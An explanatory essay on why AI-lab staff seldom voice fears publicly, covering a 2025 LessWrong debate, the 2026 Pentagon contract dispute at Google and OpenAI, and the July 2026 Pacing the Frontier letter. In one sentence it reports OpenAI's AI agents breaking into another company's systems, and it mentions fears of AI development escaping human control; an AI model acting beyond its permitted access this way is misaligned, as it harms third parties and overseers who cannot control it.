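Worried researchers who stay at their labs have seldom explained in public why they say so little. Several did in September 2025, after two outside critics challenged them on LessWrong. Ishual and Bagiński, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, argued that lab staff who privately want the race to build advanced AI to stop should say so openly while they keep their jobs. (Ishual is the pen name of Samuel Buteau.)

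### What the critics asked for

The request applied only to people who had joined a lab to make AI safer, thought the AI race was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control, and would prefer a ban on AGI to the current course. It did not require anyone to state a view they didn't hold.

Ishual and Bagiński asked these people to take a public stance, not to resign or even to work less hard. A researcher could say that her plan A was an international agreement to stop, and that her work at the lab was plan B while there was no agreement. She could say so in a comment under their post, in an essay or on a podcast. But they didn't count it as speaking out if her colleagues still couldn't tell whether she would prefer a ban to racing.

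They also wanted staff with influence to press their employers to allow such statements without official retaliation, and to say publicly if an employer refused. They wanted people outside the labs who worry about AI to praise researchers who join a lab and speak out, and to be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who join and keep quiet.

Their main argument was that countries and companies will agree to stop only if each believes that the others want to, and that experts who hide their preference make this harder to believe. They compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the United States kept building warheads while signalling that it would prefer a mutual reduction. They also warned that working inside a lab gradually changes what a person thinks, and that a custom of silence helps people hide that they joined for the salary or the interesting work.

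### Staff who did not want a ban

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the Right to Warn letter by name, did not think a ban was "remotely politically tractable", and he expected governments to implement one badly if they tried. He also did not think that making advanced AI safe was so hard that every plan short of a ban would fail. If he were to campaign for a policy, he would choose one more likely to be adopted. He asked his critics to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that silent researchers were corrupt.

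One OpenAI employee called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but put the chance of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades at "tiny". The employee reasoned that killing everyone is very hard, that few people want to do it, and that many will work to prevent it as the danger becomes apparent. The employee also argued that a general pause would deprive people of useful technology and let computing power pile up, so that progress might leap ahead once the pause ended. The employee felt good about speeding up OpenAI's work, but would happily support banning dangerous kinds of superintelligence in advance.

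Timing was another objection. One commenter, who agreed with Nanda and had signed several open letters in favour of regulation, thought a pause would probably do more good later, when there was better evidence that AI systems were misbehaving and AI could help with the safety research. A pause would probably have to end eventually, so its timing matters. Calling for one too early could also use up the political support for a later one. The commenter had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause and now considered it somewhat premature.

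Nanda also gave a reason to expect few supporters of a ban at the labs. People who think a ban is the most important goal have little reason to take a job at a lab, and those who prefer gradual improvements would gain little by risking their influence there to demand one. If most people choose their jobs this way, much of the silence is because people who would call for a ban don't apply.

### Press offices and interviews

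Some of the obstacles Nanda described would also affect researchers who did want a ban. He thought large companies let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust those employees not to cause an alarming headline. Press offices often demand the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. Podcasters usually want to interview other employees later, so they too have a reason to avoid annoying the company.

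A researcher who used an approved interview to call for a halt would therefore probably not get permission for another. Nanda did not expect the company to fire her for it, but he thought she might risk being fired if she kept going on prominent podcasts against instructions and embarrassing her employer. He also considered an unapproved interview much more serious than a provocative social media post that happened to spread widely. He was describing how he believed big companies generally work, and did not cite a written rule at Google.

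These habits affect what the public hears even if no one gets into trouble. If press offices approve only cautious speakers, the public will hear mostly from researchers who sound calm. Nanda acknowledged that viewers of one of his recent interviews might draw wrong conclusions if they assumed he was fully speaking his mind. He regretted this but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile, and said audiences should always make allowances when someone from a large company speaks in public.

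Companies also review what researchers write. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, DeepMind and OpenAI began to tighten control over what staff could publish and post online around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances and had little to do with whether the work was sound. The former employee added that the process influenced which projects people would take on, so some awkward findings may never have been produced. Even after leaving, this person asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation.

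### Influence inside the company

Nanda thought a public statement would usually fail, either because nobody noticed it or because people at the lab did and resented the trouble it caused. Senior managers might then come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less. He was sure this had already happened to some extent, given OpenAI's repeated losses of safety staff and what many people saw as an attempted coup against Altman. He stressed that he meant only that managers would prefer staff not to make such statements, not that they would seriously retaliate.

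He recommended that employees who want to change opinion inside a lab circulate a memo widely, or post convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in popular company chat channels. He also pointed out that the press office does not choose the training methods, so an employee who finds the press office strict may still be able to persuade the engineers who choose them.

Nate Soares, who had co-written a book arguing for a worldwide halt, thought this strategy misled everyone else. Several elected officials had told him they noticed how rarely lab staff called for stopping the whole industry. He wanted researchers to mention briefly and politely, whenever they gave an interview, that stopping would be better. If a lab withdrew their permission to give interviews over a remark like that, he thought they could do more good elsewhere. He believed that even a dozen respected people at one lab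 could make it easier for their colleagues to express the same opinion.

Nanda replied that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would say such a thing, and Soares agreed that 50 would be hard to reach at that point. Ten months later, more than 1,200 AI workers signed a milder statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

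A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind, who had once agreed with Nanda but now sided with Soares, had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at DeepMind. In hindsight, they could often find nothing concrete to be afraid of. Even at a time when they hardly cared about staying at OpenAI, they were scared of angering people enough to be fired. Companies' worries about publicity seemed to this person like herd behaviour, with almost everyone reacting to what they thought others were worried about. If so, a rule against retaliation would not remove the fear, because no particular threat had caused it.

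### Those who stated a stronger view

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that he had always been "loud and explicit" about his views. He wrote that "racing to build superintelligence before we know how to make it not kill everyone" seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he was still on OpenAI's technical staff in July 2026, when he compared the coming surge in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Another commenter, who opposed a ban and a pause, supported Gao's right to speak and thought OpenAI and other labs should make employees feel free to do so.

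An Anthropic employee who works on making AI more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless." The employee was about 70% confident that a global halt to AI progress for several decades, including improvements in chips and algorithms, would be much better than the present course, but would probably prefer a controlled slowdown by a factor of five to ten, with the option to pause.

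The same person said these things regularly inside Anthropic and did not find that it hurt them socially, though they expected it might at other labs. They kept building more capable systems because they thought it was valuable for Anthropic to have more influence. But they would probably quit if they thought a large fraction of staff at other labs felt the same way and would act on it. In Granovetter's terms, this is a high threshold. The employee stayed because they guessed that too few people elsewhere would quit too, and pluralistic ignorance could have led them to underestimate that number.

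Commenters disagreed about whether Gao had done what the critics asked. Nanda endorsed Gao's sentence but thought it much weaker than a call for a ban, because even someone who wanted to race until the safety problem was solved, and expected to solve it in time, could accept it. Another reader thought it clearly meant that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely and that the race should stop now. Ishual welcomed the statement but had wanted more. The number of lab employees found to "oppose the race" would therefore depend heavily on the sentence they were asked to endorse.

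### Agreement or fear

Fear is unlikely to explain all the silence. Nanda and the OpenAI employee gave detailed reasons for opposing a ban, and people who consider a ban a mistake wouldn't call for one even if they felt free to speak. They also gave those reasons on a forum where many readers wanted a ban. Nanda's comment received so many disagreement votes that one of his supporters was puzzled, although his employer would have had little reason to object to it.

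Readers cannot tell from the exchange how common such disagreement is, because frightened people are the least likely to reply. For example, a lab might have 100 safety researchers who stay silent, 20 because they oppose a ban and 80 because they are afraid. If two of the opponents reply and none of the frightened do, every reply will cite disagreement, even though fear is four times as common.

The limited evidence of fear came from people who could speak more safely. One had left OpenAI and DeepMind, and Transformer's source was an anonymous former employee. Ishual and Bagiński also included a dialogue based on many private conversations Ishual had with friends. In it, a lab employee worries about losing face with colleagues and perhaps being fired. The dialogue is weak evidence because Ishual wrote it to support an argument, but it shows the kind of reason someone might give a friend and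 leave out of a public comment.

Pressure could also distort opinion in the other direction. One commenter warned that if safety researchers were expected to denounce the race, some would make statements more extreme than their beliefs. Another saw the proposed norm as a threat, and Ishual answered that withholding respect is not a threat. But a researcher whose friends all work in AI safety might value their respect as much as her manager's. If she called for a ban to keep their respect, outsiders would learn little from her statement, just as they did from the last signatures on the letter defending Altman.

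### What surveys can and cannot show

An anonymous survey could distinguish private agreement from silence far better than a forum thread. No one appears to have asked a representative sample of staff at several frontier labs the same questions about risk, pace or a pause, and published the results with a response rate.

The best-known figures come from a survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom did not work at a frontier lab. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the survey in 2022. It invited about 4,300 researchers who had published at two large conferences, and 738 responded, or roughly 17%. Fortune (2026) reports that the typical respondent saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when the question specified that people had lost control of advanced AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control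 is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The difference shows how much the answers depend on wording. Neither question covered whether anyone should slow down.

Surveys of AI safety specialists have included some lab staff, but many of these people chose their field because they were worried about AI. Their answers are weak evidence of what an engineer who works on ChatGPT's advertising thinks.

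The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, because they expected few jobs to be left. They kept building AI anyway, some because they were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, some because they thought it was coming whatever they did, and some because they wanted to secure their own future before it arrived. So researchers can be privately pessimistic about AI's effects without opposing their employer.

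Sun also described "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, applied to people who want to slow technology down. Fear of being labeled was the most common reason for silence in Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin's 2003 interviews, and it may keep staff at AI labs silent too. But some of Sun's interviewees were friends or acquaintances, and she did not report how many people she approached or how many refused.

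One LessWrong reader proposed asking Anthropic's engineers and researchers how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 10, to stop work for two years on full pay if Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told them to and would otherwise fire them. A second version of the question added that Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed one to three years from AGI. No results appear to have been published. The survey would have measured whether staff would obey an order to pause, without distinguishing those who badly wanted a pause from those who thought the order foolish but might comply to keep their salary.

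A survey with a low response rate would leave most of the uncertainty about employees' views. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees respond and 180 of them (60%) want a slowdown, the true share could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 700 agree, to 88%, if all of them do. If 900 respond and 60% of them want a slowdown, the true share must be between 54% and 64%.

Bursztyn and colleagues' Saudi experiment suggests also asking respondents how many of their coworkers they think agree with them. The Anthropic employee who would quit if enough others felt the same way thought too few did, and nobody can tell whether that was right without answers from several labs.

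## The Pentagon dispute of 2026 at Google and OpenAI

Employees can also learn from an open letter how many colleagues share their doubts. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter asking their companies to refuse two military uses of AI that Anthropic had already refused. Nearly a thousand people eventually signed, but both companies still made deals with the Pentagon.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

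The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack.

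Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to drop these limits. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would let the government bar its contractors from using Claude. The Pentagon was meanwhile negotiating with Google and OpenAI over classified work, and xAI had agreed to such work that week, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Anthropic kept both limits. On the day of the deadline, Hegseth announced the designation and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

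### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Staff at Google and OpenAI began signing their letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", before the deadline. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they added, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

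Employees at each company did not know how many of their colleagues objected, and each company's leaders could not be sure that the other company would refuse. A public list of signatures from employees at both companies could help with both problems by making the objections common knowledge.

The organisers made the letter easy to sign. The signatories asked their leaders only to "continue to refuse" to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Employees could agree to that whether they supported most military work or opposed all of it. The word "continue" also allowed executives to comply without admitting a mistake.

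The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They checked that every signer worked at Google or OpenAI, because managers could have dismissed a list that outsiders might have padded with fake names. Employees could then choose to appear anonymously, and the organisers promised to delete the personal data of those who did. Deleting the data limited what a hacker or a court order could later reveal, but it also meant the organisers couldn't ask those signers to take a second, riskier step.

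Journalists published several counts of the letter's signatories as the list grew. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* gives one of the earliest. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter Against Pentagon* gives the last breakdown by company, but it is a weaker source and dates the letter two days too late. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* gives the highest count.

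| Source | Date of count | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Evening of 26 February | over 160 | over 40 | over 200 |
| The Decoder | About 27 February | 175 | nearly 50 | about 225 |
| Engadget | About 27 February | almost 400 | over 50 | over 450 |
| WrittenlyHub | About 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| TechRadar | After Anthropic's designation | not given | not given | nearly 1,000 |

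The number of signatures on the letter roughly tripled in about two days. Many employees may have underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them, though more of them were also learning about the letter from news coverage.

When Engadget counted 450 signatories, about half had signed by name. That is around 225 current employees, whereas only one current employee of any lab had signed the Right to Warn letter by name in 2024. But the new letter was safer to sign because, as in November 2023, employees were agreeing with at least some of the people above them. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that Friday that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

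The signers were also a small part of each workforce. The 573 at Google were about 0.3% of nearly 200,000 employees, and the 93 at OpenAI were around 1% of what Axios put at under 10,000. Most Google employees don't work on AI, so the share among its AI researchers was higher.

The letter could help the companies hold out together only if each wanted to refuse. Suppose Google would refuse if OpenAI did too, because the Pentagon could hardly punish both, but would sign if it expected OpenAI to sign. If OpenAI's leaders felt the same way, both companies might sign for fear that the other would, and evidence that both workforces objected could reassure them. But Google might prefer to sign regardless of what OpenAI did, perhaps to win the business OpenAI had turned down. Learning that OpenAI would refuse would then make signing more attractive. In Chwe's terms, the companies would have a free-rider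 problem, which common knowledge does not solve. The Pentagon also already had xAI, so it could do without either company.

OpenAI reached its deal within about a day of the first count. It said its contract protected the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Because the letter's request was narrow, a company could claim to have met it with a weak clause. According to WrittenlyHub, two OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the contract.

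### Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

Google took two more months to sign. Alexander Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spent those months trying to stop it from signing, as he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He quotes private remarks only with permission and tells readers, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly." Other parts of his account are easier to check because they involve public documents or newspaper reports.

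The campaign began over Google's work for the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026, the department's officers killed two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. He looked for a way to end the sales. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he judged that it would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He thought that AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so it might be enough for ten of them, or even one, to quit.

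Turner chose Dean, who also co-led the work on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. In 2018, Dean had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wrote to him in February, and Dean suggested emailing three chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud. Turner emailed them and none replied, but Dean agreed to meet him for lunch.

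Turner heard about the ultimatum to Anthropic at a conference in Paris on safe and ethical AI. Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, chaired the steering committee of the association that ran the conference. At Turner's urging, Russell told the closing session that the association would try to poll its members on supporting Anthropic. Nearly everyone in the hall then raised a hand in favour of a statement, but hardly anyone outside the hall could see how many people agreed. Turner writes that the association's interim director gave him several reasons for the delay, including lack of time, and that the association never held the poll or made a statement.

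On 26 February Turner posted a message in a Google DeepMind discussion channel, asking colleagues to "stand strong with Anthropic". He argued that a promise of lawful use was little reassurance, because the law allowed mass surveillance with AI. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. A heart takes a second to add and is easy to explain away, but everyone in the channel could see the total. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising through large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately.

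With help from them and a few friends, he collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's two red lines. (The New York Times reported more than 100, probably from an earlier count.) Many of the signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but the petition mentioned only Americans, to improve its chances. Turner now regrets making that concession before any negotiation had started.

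In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed, eight of them through Turner. The New York Times then reported that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, because it reminded them that the company had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. This is the best evidence that the campaign affected the negotiations at all, though it may have made the Pentagon warier of Google rather than made Google refuse.

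Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google would not agree to all lawful uses. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would, citing its many government contracts, its antitrust cases and its record of complying in less important disputes. He also used his holidays to draft a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. It required human control over each use of force and ruled out using AI to build profiles of people not already under investigation.

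The chief scientist would appoint seven senior employees to a review body that would advise on each contract. Turner tried to make this tolerable to its most likely opponents. The cloud division would get two seats, and the body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose when they had done so.

He brought the proposal to his lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Several senior employees had signalled to Turner that they would confront Pichai if Dean did. In Granovetter's terms, each had a threshold of one person, who had to be Dean.

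On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not respond at first. After he reminded them, one sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Turner still had no evaluation when Google signed.

Google later told Business Insider that it had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. His own account partly supports this, since Dean met him, Hassabis forwarded the proposal and the junior policy staff liked it. Nothing he describes suggests that the company punished him, and his experience was closer to the futility that Morrison and Milliken described.

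Turner also concludes from the lack of binding limits in the final contract that Dean never threatened to resign. That inference is weak, because the contract would have been the same if Dean had made the threat and Pichai had rejected it. Dean left Google in August 2026, and nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon.

### The April letter and Google's deal

On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. The organisers said the signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," the employees wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They added that their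 closeness to the technology made them responsible for preventing its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (2026).

This request was much broader than February's. The signers reasoned that Google couldn't check compliance with a ban on particular uses, because forbidden uses could occur in classified work without its knowledge. They had a point, since Google had said in 2025 that government customers could run Gemini at the Top Secret level on air-gapped equipment, which has no connection to outside networks. But a broader request also loses some supporters. Turner signed although he thought a ban on all classified contracts drew the line in the wrong place.

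The letter came too late to influence the terms. By the next day, The Information had reported that Google had signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and says Google never announced it internally. Google called the deal an amendment to an existing contract, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that such deals were worth up to $200 million per company.

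In the contract wording that Turner quotes, the parties agreed that Google's AI was not meant for mass surveillance at home or for weapons that act without human oversight, and that it "should not be used for" either. This is softer than the ban that some news reports described. The parties also agreed that Google had no right to control or veto lawful government decisions. Turner considers these terms even weaker than OpenAI's contract.

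On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, called them a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic. The announcement also created common knowledge, since any company still thinking of refusing could see that most of its rivals had agreed.

Google said in May that it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. He added that Google's principles had not changed, because the benefits of a project still had to substantially outweigh the risks.

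Turner disputed that last claim in the staff channel on his final day. Google's 2018 principles had ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and in February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed those prohibitions. Many colleagues replied to Turner that they were disappointed. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* reports that he resigned in June and published his essay on 15 July. He had no new job and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

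### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

The organisers of the April letter said "Maven is not over" in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2026). Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When Google's staff learned in 2018 that the company was working on it, about 4,000 signed a petition and about a dozen resigned, according to press reports at the time. Google said it would not pursue further work on Maven and published the principles that ruled out weapons. It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year.

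Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees then, so nearly 5% had signed. The April 2026 letter had about 600 signatures from a workforce of 195,000, or 0.3%. A larger share might have achieved more, but would not have been enough by itself. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at DeepMind, around 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

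Protest had also become riskier. In 2019 Google issued guidelines that discouraged political debate at work, and in 2023 it cut about 12,000 jobs. البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024), an Arabic report based on one in TIME, states that earlier that year Google dismissed dozens of staff who opposed military uses of its technology in Israel. In 2018 an engineer who objected to military AI could easily find a similar job at a company that did no such work, but by May 2026 most of the obvious alternatives had signed agreements like Google's.

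Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that people there feared retaliation. "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak," she said, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*. Google replied that it has channels where employees can safely raise concerns and strict policies against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Some staff criticised the company openly and kept their jobs. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, posted on 28 April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there, and stayed until he resigned in October.

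The greatest change was probably in what Google risked by refusing. In 2018 it could drop Maven and lose little more than the contract, but in 2026 the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor. The new deal involved little money for a company of Google's size, but Google's exposure to the government was large, as Turner had pointed out in the memo.

Google could not know how the courts would treat the designations. In August a California court ruled that one of the two was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges did not require hostile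 intent. They accepted the Pentagon's worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation.

By that reasoning, a company that keeps some limits on military use may give the government grounds to exclude it. Seventeen former national security officials similarly warned in October that the ruling could discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

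Government pressure also explains why eight companies with very different workforces all accepted similar terms within a few months. It does not fully explain Google's decision, because Google had removed its ban on weapons work a year before the ultimatum. Geoffrey Hinton speculated in 2025 that Google removed the ban because it feared ill treatment by the Trump administration, but stressed that he had no inside information. Google's leaders may instead have come to believe, as Hassabis said, that democracies needed their help.

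Many employees may have thought the US military should have the best available AI. More than 99% of Google's staff did not sign the April letter, and nobody polled them. Some were afraid, and others never saw the letter or had no opinion, but those who held this view had no reason to sign.

### Objecting and quitting

After the letters, employees who objected knew that hundreds of colleagues agreed with them, but neither they nor Pichai knew how many would give anything up over the dispute.

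Suppose a company expects to lose $2 billion if it refuses a government demand, and estimates that each senior researcher who quits costs it $20 million. Refusing is cheaper only if the company expects more than 100 of them to leave if it complies. A letter with 600 signatures could be followed by five departures or by 200. If executives expect five, they will sign the contract even if the letter is sincere.

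Employees face the same uncertainty about one another, so Turner did not try to build a large coalition of people prepared to resign. He thought Pichai could break up such a coalition by offering its most senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would doubt that anyone else was still committed, and each would see little point in quitting alone.

The 2026 resignations came after Google had signed its deal, whereas those over Maven came before it had decided whether to continue, and so showed its leaders that they might lose more staff if it did. Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal by July, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped work the day after the deal became public, using sick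 leave and holiday, and formally left in October. With Kirsch, that makes four people who have publicly linked their departure to Google's military work, equal to less than 1% of the signers of the April letter. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to, but gave no total.

The dispute still did Google some harm. Fortune (2026) listed a "very public fight" with staff over defence contracts among DeepMind's troubles that summer, along with delayed models and the loss of prominent researchers. Employees also learned that they could organise across rival companies, and some did so again in July with the Pacing the Frontier letter.

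In early May, DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise over the military contracts (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026), a more durable way to organise than writing letters. British unions have to ballot their members before calling a strike. Both the staff and Google would learn from such a ballot how many people were willing to stop work together, which they could not learn from the letters.

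## The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement warning that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's control. Most gave their names, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Two years earlier, only five current employees had signed the Right to Warn letter, one of them by name. The new letter is the strongest evidence against the idea that lab staff keep their worries to themselves, but it's less clear that the signatories were disagreeing with their employers.

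### What the signatories requested

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a very short letter, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing their successors. Nobody can predict how much faster progress would then become, but people might no longer be able to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has yet worked out how to slow everyone down together.

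The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down now. They did not describe the tools or say what would justify using them. Experts told Nolan that labs wanted government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some compared this to nuclear arms control.

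An employee could therefore sign even if she thought the current pace was fine. She also didn't have to criticise her employer, since the request was to the US government and named no company. Many employees were already alarmed, because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### How the signatures were collected

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic circulated the petition before it was published, and some shared it with colleagues at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the day after the launch that the company had helped shape the petition's language,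 Axios reported.

The organisers held the names back until the launch, so nobody had to speak first. They don't appear to have said whether they promised to wait for a minimum number of signatures, or whether early signatories could see who else had signed. If a hesitant engineer could see her chief scientist's name on the list, she would know that signing was safe. Otherwise she would have to rely on what colleagues told her and what her company had already said in public.

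People could also sign anonymously, with only their employer shown. The organisers had some say in how names appeared. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name, but that the organisers thought his pseudonym was "cooler". The organisers also put executives and well-known researchers at the top of the list, where other employees would see them first.

### How many signed

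The letter had 1,134 signatories at the end of launch day, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy saved that evening (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The few others worked at companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company.

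The number of signatures rose by 190, or about 17%, in the five days after the launch. Signatures on the February letter about the Pentagon had roughly tripled in two days. If thousands of employees had been silent only because they underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them, the news that more than 1,100 had signed should have brought in many more. Perhaps most employees willing to sign had already done so while the petition was circulating privately, but the slow growth is still evidence against a large hidden group that was only waiting for a published count before signing.

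Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed the letter by the evening of the launch. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the estimates in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
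| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn can include former employees who haven't updated their profiles, and it misses staff without profiles. Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which may also have picked up mentions in signatories' comments.

The Google figure is the least reliable. Trask's 10,219 seems to be an estimate of DeepMind's staff, but some of the signatories worked elsewhere in Google, including a security executive in its cloud business. Dividing the 199 signatures by Google's entire workforce of about 195,000 lowers the share to 0.1%. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable. It would close only if LinkedIn's figures for the relative size of the two companies were off by a factor of three.

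### What it means not to have signed

About 96% of the staff in Trask's estimate did not sign, but this does not mean they disagreed with the letter. Some had probably not seen it before the launch. Others may have found the request too weak or vague, distrusted government control of AI, or thought the subject was outside their job. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

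A low share of signatures can be consistent with majority support. In a lab of 10,000 people, the organisers might reach 1,000 before publication. If 660 of those agreed with the letter and half of them signed, it would have signatures from 330 people, or 3.3% of the staff, even though 66% of those who saw it agreed with it. This explanation is weaker for the days after the launch, when any employee who followed the news could have read the letter and signed it.

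The small share of employees who signed makes the signatures more believable in one respect, because few people can have signed merely to avoid standing out. Thousands of their colleagues did not sign in July 2026, whereas only 23 OpenAI employees did not sign the November 2023 letter defending Altman. Some may still have signed to please a manager or a friend who had asked them.

### The argument over the wording

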